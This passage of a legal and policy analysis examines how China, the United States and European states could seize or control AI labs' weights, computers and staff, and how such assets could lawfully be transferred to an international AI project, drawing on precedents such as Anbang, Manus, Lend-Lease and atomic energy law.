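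If France only wanted to use Mistral's models, it might not need nationalization or requisition. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, and the armed forces ministry already has a framework agreement with the company. A takeover would mostly give the state Mistral's unpublished models, its computers and a team that could leave once any requisition ended.

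## What legal hold does China have over its AI firms?

Chinese officials can often get what they want from a company without taking it over, whereas a European government that wanted to take over an AI lab would usually have to pass a law and then defend the price in court. Part of Chinese officials' power comes from written law, which lets them take property or demand data. The rest comes from their control of the licenses, stock listings and travel permits that a company needs. A company that refuses one request may find that its other applications stall.

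### Taking property

Article 13 of China's constitution lets the state take private property "in the public interest" if it follows the law and pays compensation. The state may expropriate the property, which transfers ownership permanently, or requisition it for temporary use. The Civil Code of 2020 provides for "fair and reasonable compensation" in both cases. Under the Legislation Law, only a statute passed by the national legislature can authorize the taking of private property, so a ministry could not lawfully seize a lab by issuing a regulation.

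The Civil Code's detailed rules on expropriation concern land and buildings. Its rule on requisition also covers movable goods, but only in an emergency such as a natural disaster or an epidemic, and the state must return what it used. Officials could rely on these rules to occupy a data center. The rules apply less clearly to model weights, because the code treats data separately from land and goods and leaves the details to other laws.

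No published statute expressly lets the government take an AI developer's weights or shares. The legislature's Standing Committee, which usually meets every two months, could pass such a law at its next session, and no Chinese court could strike it down.

### The mobilization law

In a military crisis the government would more likely turn to the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. The Standing Committee adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. The revised law defines mobilization as a response to threats to "national sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* shows that the 2010 law already covered threats short of war, but the list it gives doesn't include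 development interests. Beijing could plausibly claim that a foreign embargo on AI chips threatens those interests.

NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), the draft that legislators considered in April, shows how requisition would work. The final law has two more articles and may differ in places. Under the draft, the Standing Committee decides on mobilization and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take the necessary measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

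If state reserves cannot meet the need in time once mobilization begins, local governments may requisition facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials" that an organization owns or uses. Chinese officials could therefore take computers that an AI lab only rents, whereas US officials acting under section 18 may need a separate order to the data center's owner. The Chinese officials would have to return the property afterward and pay for direct economic losses, which probably would not include the loss of customers who left in the meantime.

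The draft also requires suppliers of technology, data and software to put military research and production first, much as a rated order does under the Defense Production Act. Unlike the American law, it also covers people. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform defense service if called, and specialists can be older. If the government could assign engineers to such work, it would have a power that the Thirteenth Amendment almost certainly denies to an American president. If a company refused to hand over property, officials would set a deadline, after which they could use force and impose a fine.

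Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that this legal structure treats models such as Kimi K3, made by the Beijing lab Moonshot, as assets the state can mobilize. That seems right for access to a model the military needs, but less certain for ownership of the weights. The requisition clause lists physical things, and a duty to supply software first does not require a company to give up every copy. An official could still stretch "other materials" to include weights, with little reason to fear that a judge would object.

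In *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War interprets the revised law as replacing requisition with expropriation, which implies more permanent control. However, the official summary lists both powers, and the state could already "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilization under Article 51 of the National Defense Law (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020).

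### Demands for data

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with law. Intelligence agencies can request help without a judge's approval, and anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in a serious case. Foreign critics often read the article as an unlimited duty to obey. Chinese officials reply that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of citizens and companies. The law doesn't specify what help a company must give, so a lab that wanted to refuse a request would have no obvious text to rely on.

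The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which almost certainly includes model weights. Police and state security agencies that need data to protect national security or investigate a crime must go through a strict approval procedure, and the company holding the data must then cooperate. This is probably the clearest written legal basis for obtaining a copy of a lab's weights in peacetime. But the law does not give the state ownership of what it collects, or expressly allow officials to pass a company's model to its competitors.

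The Cybersecurity Law also requires firms to give the same agencies technical support. Regulators also examine how labs handle data. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was reportedly checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspected transfers of user requests involving Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays American press reports.

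### Patents and exports

The Patent Law lets the patent office license an invention to others without the owner's consent in a "national emergency or any extraordinary state of affairs", or when the public interest requires it. The licensee must pay the owner a royalty. China is not publicly known to have granted such a license, and the power would have the same gaps for AI as its American and British counterparts.

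Export controls are more useful to Beijing because they can keep a technology in the country. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added "personalized information push services based on data analysis" to its list of restricted technologies. That description fits the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, so ByteDance, TikTok's owner, needed a Chinese license to transfer it to an American buyer. A similar entry for training methods would let Beijing veto a lab's participation in a foreign joint project.

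### Taking over Anbang

Chinese regulators have used an industry-specific statute to take over a large private company. Anbang was an insurer that sold short-term investment products and used the money to buy foreign assets. On 23 February 2018, the insurance regulator took control of the company for a year. The Insurance Law allows this when illegal conduct seriously threatens an insurer's ability to pay its customers. A team of officials replaced the board and managers and exercised the shareholders' powers.

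In April an industry rescue fund put 60.8 billion yuan, nearly $10 billion, into Anbang and ended up with about 98 percent of its shares. In May a court sentenced the chairman, Wu Xiaohui, to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. Regulators extended their control of the company by a year, sold some of its assets and moved its main insurance businesses to a new company called Dajia.

China has no comparable law for AI developers. If the legislature passed one, officials could take over a lab's management as quickly as they did Anbang's, but they would get less from it. A hotel keeps most of its value when its owner goes to prison, but a lab might lose much of its value if its imprisoned founder was also the person who best understood how to train its models.

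### Party organizations and special shares

The Communist Party has members inside most large companies. The Company Law requires firms to let them set up a Party organization, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three members. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and it has no vote on the board. Its real influence depends a good deal on who runs it, because a Party secretary who is also a senior manager can raise the Party's wishes in any meeting.

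The state can get a vote on a company's board by buying what officials call a special management share, usually 1 percent of a subsidiary. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held licenses for ByteDance's Chinese apps. The buyer appointed an official, Wu Shugang, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a related company took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou and also got a board seat.

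As with the American government's special share in U.S. Steel, the rights attached to the stakes matter far more than their size. The stakes appear mainly to help officials supervise news and video. A director of a small subsidiary can warn the government about a plan or argue against it, but he sits several levels below the group's parent, and his one vote in three cannot force the subsidiary to surrender anything.

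State investors also hold ordinary shares in some labs. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These kinds of investors can attach conditions, such as opening a local office, and can refuse to fund the next round.

### Licenses, fines and listings

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator can therefore cut off much of a lab's consumer income. The rules exempt models that a company builds for research and doesn't offer to the public, so they give officials no clear power to stop a training run.

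The halted listing of Ant, the payments company founded by Jack Ma of Alibaba, shows how much pressure regulators can apply without taking property. Ant planned to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, which would have been the largest share sale ever. Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech on 24 October, and they summoned him and Ant's top executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment, and the Hong Kong listing was halted too.

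Ant then spent more than two years reorganizing under the regulators' supervision. A state-owned company from Hangzhou bought 10 percent of its consumer lending business, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 percent. Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan that July. Ant had lent to hundreds of millions of people while putting up little of its own capital, so the regulators had grounds for concern. But other founders also saw what could follow public criticism. Alibaba, fined 18.2 billion yuan under antitrust law in April 2021, publicly accepted the penalty and did not sue.

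### Researchers who need permission to travel

Chinese agencies have begun requiring some AI founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources. State companies have long held the passports of senior staff, but such limits are unusual at private firms. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare knowledge could be restricted even if her manager is not. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment.

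By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip company leaders also needed permission even for short trips, InternetUA reports. The government hasn't published a rule for these limits, but the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets it stop citizens from leaving if a cabinet department decides that their departure could harm national security or interests.

These travel limits keep tacit knowledge in China, which American law could not easily do. But they don't make anyone work harder or share a method with a rival. They may also drive away the people Beijing most wants to keep, because an ambitious engineer could emigrate early in her career, before officials consider her important. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done well at bringing talent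 home, but that researchers' return trips might now be "one way journeys".

### Manus

Beijing's handling of Manus is the best recent example of how it uses several tools together. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. A Chinese team founded the company, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and closed its operations in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

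China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Its one-sentence statement did not name Meta, according to Michigan Public (2026).

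The commission used the foreign investment security review, a system dating from 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that this was the system's first public use. The review covers foreign control of companies in fields including "key technologies". An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. According to O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), other laws suited Beijing less because export and data rules could not reverse a change of ownership, and an antitrust case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision.

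Manus had a Singapore headquarters and an American owner, so the commission's jurisdiction was disputable. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, expects Chinese regulators to look at where a company's technology, people and data came from, and to give little weight to where it is registered. A foreign court might not have enforced the order. But the founders were in China, and Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers, so both had good reasons to comply.

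By June Meta had cut off Manus's access to its internal data, and early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On 1 September Manus said it was operating independently again under its founding team (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). According to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, its two founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore that month, and the company raised more than $500 million from Chinese and other investors in October. The founders' appearance in Singapore suggests that the exit ban had ended.

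The investors may even have done well. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) cites press reports that valued Manus at about $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, though the company has not confirmed the figure. Beijing stopped an American company from owning the technology. As far as anyone has reported, it did not take the technology for itself, and Manus is still based in Singapore.

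### Could a company sue?

Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a Chinese company can challenge in court a fine, a refused license, an expropriation or the compensation offered for it. The court may cancel the decision if officials lacked authority, had too little evidence, violated required procedures or acted in an obviously unreasonable way. Chinese courts hear hundreds of thousands of administrative cases a year, and companies sometimes win against local agencies.

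The law also excludes the cases that would matter most to an AI lab. Courts may not hear challenges to acts of state in defense or foreign affairs, which would probably cover a decision to mobilize. They also may not review decisions that a statute makes final, and the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Meta and Manus therefore could not contest the April order in a Chinese court. Courts cannot review instructions from a Party committee either, because the Party is not an administrative agency.

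The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, provides for equal treatment of private companies and equal access to markets. It requires officials to stay strictly within their legal powers when they expropriate property and to pay fair compensation. It also restricts a common abuse in which police seize the assets of companies in other regions to raise money. However, the law reaffirms the Party's leadership and creates no new court or remedy. An AI lab might succeed in using it to challenge an illegal city fee, but would be much less likely to succeed against a central agency that invoked national security.

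Most companies don't test these limits against central regulators. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* notes that China's courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party. A company that won in court would also still need the losing agency's approval for its next product. American labs depend on their government for contracts and permits too, but Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won one of its two cases and kept raising money. A Chinese founder who tried the same would be putting themselves at risk as well as the company, as the exit bans on Manus's founders suggest.

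### How much can Beijing command?

One view is that Beijing can direct any Chinese company at will, whatever the statutes say. A lot of evidence supports this. Regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before it was due, and Meta gave up a company it had already bought and begun to integrate. On this view, a gap in the expropriation rules hardly matters, because founders will cooperate when a senior official asks them to.

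The opposing view is that Beijing could do these things, but the harm to China's economy and AI industry would usually be too great. The campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 helped wipe more than a trillion dollars off their market value and discouraged private investment. The government has since tried to repair the damage. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a public meeting. Beijing also needs private labs to catch up with American ones, which gives it a strong reason not to frighten them.

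Local governments also make it harder for Beijing to control AI companies. Cities compete for these companies by offering money, land and cheap computing, and each wants to keep the jobs and taxes. Beijing tried for decades to merge China's many carmakers into a few large groups, but local officials kept protecting their own. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, would have similar reasons to resist a national project that moved their researchers to Beijing.

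Offshore company structures limit what a seizure would capture. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance have parent companies in the Cayman Islands that control licensed Chinese companies partly through contracts. If the state seized the Chinese company, it would get the licenses, staff and machines in China, but it would not automatically get overseas data centers, foreign bank accounts or the shares that foreigners own in the parent. The structure still gives foreign investors little protection inside China, because the contracts depend on Chinese courts for enforcement.

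Both views fit the record, depending on what officials asked for. Beijing has been very good at stopping things such as a listing, a foreign sale or a trip abroad. There is much less evidence that it can compel a private lab to invent something or work well with a competitor.

There is no public case of Beijing merging rival AI labs. It merged the country's two big train makers into CRRC in 2015, but the state already controlled both. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance have different owners and compete for the same engineers. There is also no public case of officials using the mobilization or intelligence laws to take a lab's model weights, although one would probably be kept secret.

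If China agreed to join an international project, officials could quickly ban Chinese labs from training large models without permission, and could probably obtain copies of their weights. Those copies might add little, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models. Partners would also want the labs' engineers, who would need the Chinese government's permission to visit a shared site abroad.

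## Can seized assets lawfully be given to an international body?

A government that has lawfully taken a lab's model weights may still have no power to give them away. In the United States, the law that lets officials take property usually limits what they can do with it, and Congress has the main authority to dispose of government property.

A government can pass on only the rights it holds. A president who took over a data center under section 18 could not lend the machines to a joint project, because he could use them only for military orders. If the Pentagon got a licensed copy of a model under the Defense Production Act, it would probably have no right to share that copy with the project. Eminent domain is different because it can give the government title. If the government bought all the lab's shares, the company would still own the weights, and its board could sign a contract with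 the project.

The Property Clause of the Constitution gives Congress the power "to dispose of" territory and "other Property belonging to the United States", which includes seized assets once the government owns them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gratiot* (1840), a case about lead mines, that disposing of property includes leasing it. Lending government computers or licensing government-owned weights therefore needs a legal basis, just as giving them away does.

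Officials who hold a lab's secrets without owning them also risk prosecution, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorizes it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation doesn't count as authorization unless Congress gave the agency power to issue it.

### By treaty

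In 1977 President Carter agreed by treaty to hand the Panama Canal to Panama. Sixty members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that only a law passed by both houses could dispose of federal property. They lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), with one judge dissenting. The majority reasoned that the Property Clause gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property but doesn't make that power exclusive. The clause uses the same introductory words as the grant of Congress's power over foreign trade, which treaties also regulate. At the Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman had proposed that no treaty should give up territorial rights without the legislature's approval, but the delegates chose to require a two-thirds vote in the Senate instead.

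On that reasoning, a treaty could transfer weights and computers to an international body without a vote in the House. The House would still have to approve spending on the project's electricity and any purchase of the lab, because money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation law. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such a transfer needs a House vote, so a lab could ask it to adopt the dissenting judge's view.

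Congress can also attach conditions to a transfer that a treaty has promised. Before handing over certain Panama Canal property, the president had to send Congress a report that identified the property, certified whether Panama was complying with the treaty and explained the timing of the transfer, according to OpenJurist's *Part 5*.

The United States and Panama came closer to pooling in an earlier set of draft treaties, which they never ratified. The Legislative Reference Service, Congress's research arm, described a "Joint Administration" that would have had the use of the Panama Canal. The American president would have appointed five of its nine board members and Panama's president the other four.

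### By statute

The president can also make an agreement that Congress approves by ordinary law. This takes a majority in each house and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, while a treaty needs 67 if every senator votes. A single statute can do everything the project needs, including providing money, permitting officials to share trade secrets and setting penalties for leaks.

Congress can give its approval in advance, as it did in March 1941 to supply Britain and other countries fighting Germany. The National Archives' *Lend-Lease Act (1941)* shows that the president could "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" defense articles and share plans, designs and other information about them. Sixteen days after the act became law, Congress appropriated $7 billion for the program, according to the U.S. government's *First Report Under the Act of March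 11, 1941 (Lend-Lease Act)* (1941).

Lend-Lease contained limits that would suit model weights. A recipient government had to promise not to pass anything on, or let outsiders use it, without the president's consent. American patent owners kept their right to royalties. The main powers were due to expire in June 1943 unless Congress ended them sooner. But the recipients had to be governments, so an AI version would also have to name the international body as an eligible recipient.

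### By the president alone

Six months before Lend-Lease, Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain 50 old destroyers in return for the right to lease naval and air bases. He did it by executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress. He sent Congress the documents afterward, including a legal opinion from his attorney general, Robert Jackson, according to the American Presidency Project.

The opinion gives a president less freedom than the deal suggests. Jackson (1940), in *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers*, relied on the president's powers as commander in chief and over foreign relations, but also on statutes. An 1883 law on selling naval ships recognized that the president could direct otherwise, and a 1940 law let the government give up military equipment once officers had certified it as non-essential. The Navy came under pressure to certify the destroyers.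 Jackson also stressed that the United States was making no promises for the future. Such promises would normally have required a Senate vote, and a joint AI project would consist largely of them. A leading model would also be hard to certify as non-essential.

The Arms Export Control Act is probably the best existing statute for a president who wants to avoid a new vote in Congress. It lets the government sell or lease defense articles to eligible countries and international organizations, under conditions that include notifying Congress of large deals. The president must be able to end a lease at any time. A model that the military had adapted for targeting might count as a defense article, but it is less clear that a general-purpose model would.

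| Route | Weights the government owns | Computers the government owns | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Can transfer title without the House | Can transfer them, but can't fund their running costs | Can override an older secrecy law |
| Agreement approved by statute | Can transfer title and fix terms for the lab | Can transfer them and fund them | Can permit sharing and punish leaks |
| Executive agreement | Only under an existing law on disposal | Only under an existing law on disposal | Can share classified information that no statute restricts |

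### What Congress did with atomic energy

The closest precedent for pooling is American policy on atomic energy after 1945. The United States proposed international ownership in June 1946 and made sharing illegal less than two months later.

A government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended a global authority for the dangerous parts of nuclear work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, turned this into a formal offer. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage every plant making fissile material in dangerous quantities and own what those plants produced. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. It would spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country held them all.

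Baruch proposed that the United States hand over control in stages. It would first disclose enough for other countries to understand the proposal, disclose more once they had ratified the treaty, and give up national control as each later stage required. He made the offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes". The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and refused to give up its veto over punishing violators, so the plan never reached the Senate.

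The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government title to all fissile material in the country and forbade officials to distribute any of it to a foreign government. Officials also could not exchange information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place. But under section 8, a later treaty, or an agreement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting part of the Act. The president could therefore still join an international authority, but only through such a treaty or agreement.

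Congress can override a president's agreement with another country by passing a statute, as it did with Britain in 1946. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of it. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A country that sent researchers or chips to an American-led AI project relying only on a president's promise would be taking the same risk.

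Congress later relaxed the ban. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed officials to share some restricted data after a presidential determination. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created agreements for cooperation, which set the terms for nuclear trade with another country. If a president exempts an agreement from any of the usual requirements, it takes effect only after Congress approves it by joint resolution, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

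Section 124 of the 1954 Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *International atomic pool*, lets the president join a group of nations to cooperate on nonmilitary uses of atomic energy, but only through an agreement for cooperation. This would be a useful model for an AI statute, although "nonmilitary" would be much harder to apply to AI, because the same system can be used to write hospital software and to attack a power grid.

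The U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material* lets officials supply the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, with 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, 500 grams of uranium-233 and 3 kilograms of plutonium, plus an amount matching what other members had supplied by June 1960. To supply more, officials must notify Congress and wait 60 days. The recipient normally pays at least the domestic price, and officials may agree to buy back what it doesn't use.

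Quantity limits work for uranium because a country needs a certain amount to build a bomb. They would not work for model weights, since anyone with one copy can make a thousand more. Congress could sensibly limit how much computing the project gets, but for weights it would have to limit who can hold a copy and where.

### Ownership without possession

European countries put nuclear material under international ownership without moving it. Since 1958 the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has owned the special fissile material in its member states, apart from material for defense. Companies that lawfully hold the material have an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and other duties. Euratom records the value of each company's holding in a special account, and any gain or loss in that value goes to the company.

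Euratom's title to fissile material gives it a legal basis for monitoring and controlling the material, but few of the usual rights of ownership. This also made the title easy to end. Under the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, fissile material on British territory stopped being Euratom's property at the end of the transition period, and ownership passed to whoever had the right to use it, without the material having to cross a border. The United States had done something similar in 1964, when Congress ended the title it had given the government over privately held material, as the U.S. Code's *Domestic distribution of special nuclear material* records.

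An AI project could do the same by holding legal title to the weights while each lab kept a copy and continued to sell access to it. The project could then inspect the copies and forbid their export, but it could not stop a member state from keeping everything.

### The former owner's objections

If Congress took a lab's weights by eminent domain to give them to a joint project, the lab would argue that this was not a public use. In *Kohl v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court described eminent domain as a power to take property for a government's own public uses, not for another government's.

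The government's best reply is that it has taken private property expressly to give it to a foreign country before, in El Paso, Texas. The Rio Grande had shifted south in the 19th century, and Mexico claimed land that ended up on the American side. The two countries settled the dispute by treaty in 1963. The next year, Congress authorized officials to buy or condemn the land promised to Mexico, and more than 5,000 people had to move.

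Mexico had a serious claim to that land, whereas an international body would have no claim to a lab's weights. Even so, the government would probably win if the United States got security or access in return, because courts have deferred heavily to legislatures since *Kelo*. The government's case would be weakest if the project could exclude Americans from using the model.

Transferring a model abroad would not automatically increase the compensation owed to the lab, even if nine governments wanted the model instead of one. The lab would have a good claim to more if the government had paid only for its own use and later shared the weights. For example, a lab that had sold $3 billion of services a year to customers in partner countries might lose all of those sales once those countries' governments could run the model themselves.

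### Orders from an international body

If an American lab started a large training run that Forethought's project had refused to approve, the project would need a court to stop it. Two rulings suggest that a treaty alone might not be enough for a court to do so.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group claimed that the Environmental Protection Agency had violated decisions made by countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. The decisions addressed how much methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the United States could exempt from a ban. The D.C. Circuit held that they were international political commitments, not law that an American court could enforce. It reasoned that treating them as law would mean Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional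 problems.

In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a ruling of the International Court of Justice or by the president's instruction to follow it. The international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners who had not been informed of their right to contact their consulate, and President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court reasoned that the relevant treaties did not make such rulings enforceable in American courts and that Congress had passed no law to do so.

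Congress could largely avoid both problems by having an American agency license large training runs. The agency would consider the project's decision but make its own, and a lab could challenge the agency's decision in court. This would be much safer than a law requiring the agency to follow the project's decisions, though partner governments might not trust an arrangement that let American officials overrule them.

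### Can a later president leave?

A president can probably withdraw the United States from a treaty without Congress's approval, unless Congress has forbidden it. President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by members of Congress without deciding whether he had that power. Presidents have since left several treaties on their own. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on that law.

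Agreements approved by statute can be just as fragile. Congress approved American membership in the World Health Organization in 1948 but reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, and President Trump ordered a withdrawal in January 2025. Congress can also pass a law that overrides a treaty in American courts, even if doing so puts the country in breach of its international obligations.

Leaving an international body ends a country's future duties but does not by itself return property the country has already transferred. American law protects an international organization's property from confiscation once a president has designated the organization for that protection. A president may revoke the designation, so the law would be a weak defense for model weights stored on a server in Virginia.

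Forethought's plan for joint control of encrypted weights would protect the partners better, because a president who seized the server could not decrypt them alone. But he could still run any separate copy the American lab or government had kept, so the partners would have to verify that none existed.

### Transfers by other countries

British ministers can negotiate a treaty without a parliamentary vote. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must normally lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can vote against ratification, and can do so again each time ministers retry. The House of Lords can object to ratification but not block it. Ministers may skip the procedure in exceptional cases, and it doesn't apply to nonbinding memorandums.

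A ratified treaty does not change British law, so Parliament would have to pass an act before an international project could give orders to a British lab. The act that nationalized the lab should also say what ministers may do with its assets. In *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that ministers must use a statutory power for the purposes of the act that grants it. If Parliament had nationalized a lab to keep its technology in Britain, ministers could hardly use that act to send the lab's model weights abroad.

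Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law lets the federal parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organizations by ordinary statute. Germany would need such a law to let the project issue binding orders to German companies, but probably not to lend it computers. Owners whose property is taken also get more protection in Germany than in the United States. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court blocked the expropriation of farmland for a Daimler-Benz test track, because no statute clearly allowed taking land for a private company in order to create jobs. A German law for seizing AI assets would therefore have to state from the start that one purpose is their use by the international project.

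In China, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify or end important treaties. The cabinet approves many lesser agreements and exercises the state's ownership rights over most state property. If the state already owned a model, the same small group of leaders could arrange both the treaty and the transfer, and courts would be unlikely to interfere. For the same reason, partners would have little legal protection if those leaders changed their minds.

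### Lending, licensing and giving

Suppose the American government owns a lab's current model and a data center outright, and has joined a project with eight other countries. It could contribute in three ways.

The government could lend the project computing time. A hypothetical loan of 10,000 chips for 90 days would provide 21.6 million chip-hours, worth $43.2 million at $2 an hour. Congress should authorize such a loan, given that nuclear law lets officials give a group of nations only $50,000 of material a year free of charge for research. Computing time is the easiest contribution to undo, because the government can cut off access in minutes and still has every chip. However, it would not receive a model the project had already trained on the chips unless the agreement gave it a copy.

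The government could instead license the project to use its weights. The license could include the Lend-Lease rule against passing anything on to others, and could end on 30 days' notice. These terms would be easier to enforce if the model stayed in an American data center and partners sent it questions over the internet. Ending the license would then work almost as well as ending a loan of computers, though partners might have trained their own models on the answers. If each partner had a copy of the weights, the government would have to trust eight countries to delete them.

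Transferring title is the hardest option to undo. The project could alter the model, copy it and license it to others, and a later American government would have to either negotiate its return or break its commitments. A buyback clause like the one for uranium would help very little, because the project could return the file but keep what its engineers had learned from it. If the partners insist on title, the Euratom arrangement would be the safest form for the United States, since the project would own the weights while the only copies stayed in American hands. The partners would probably refuse it for the same reason.
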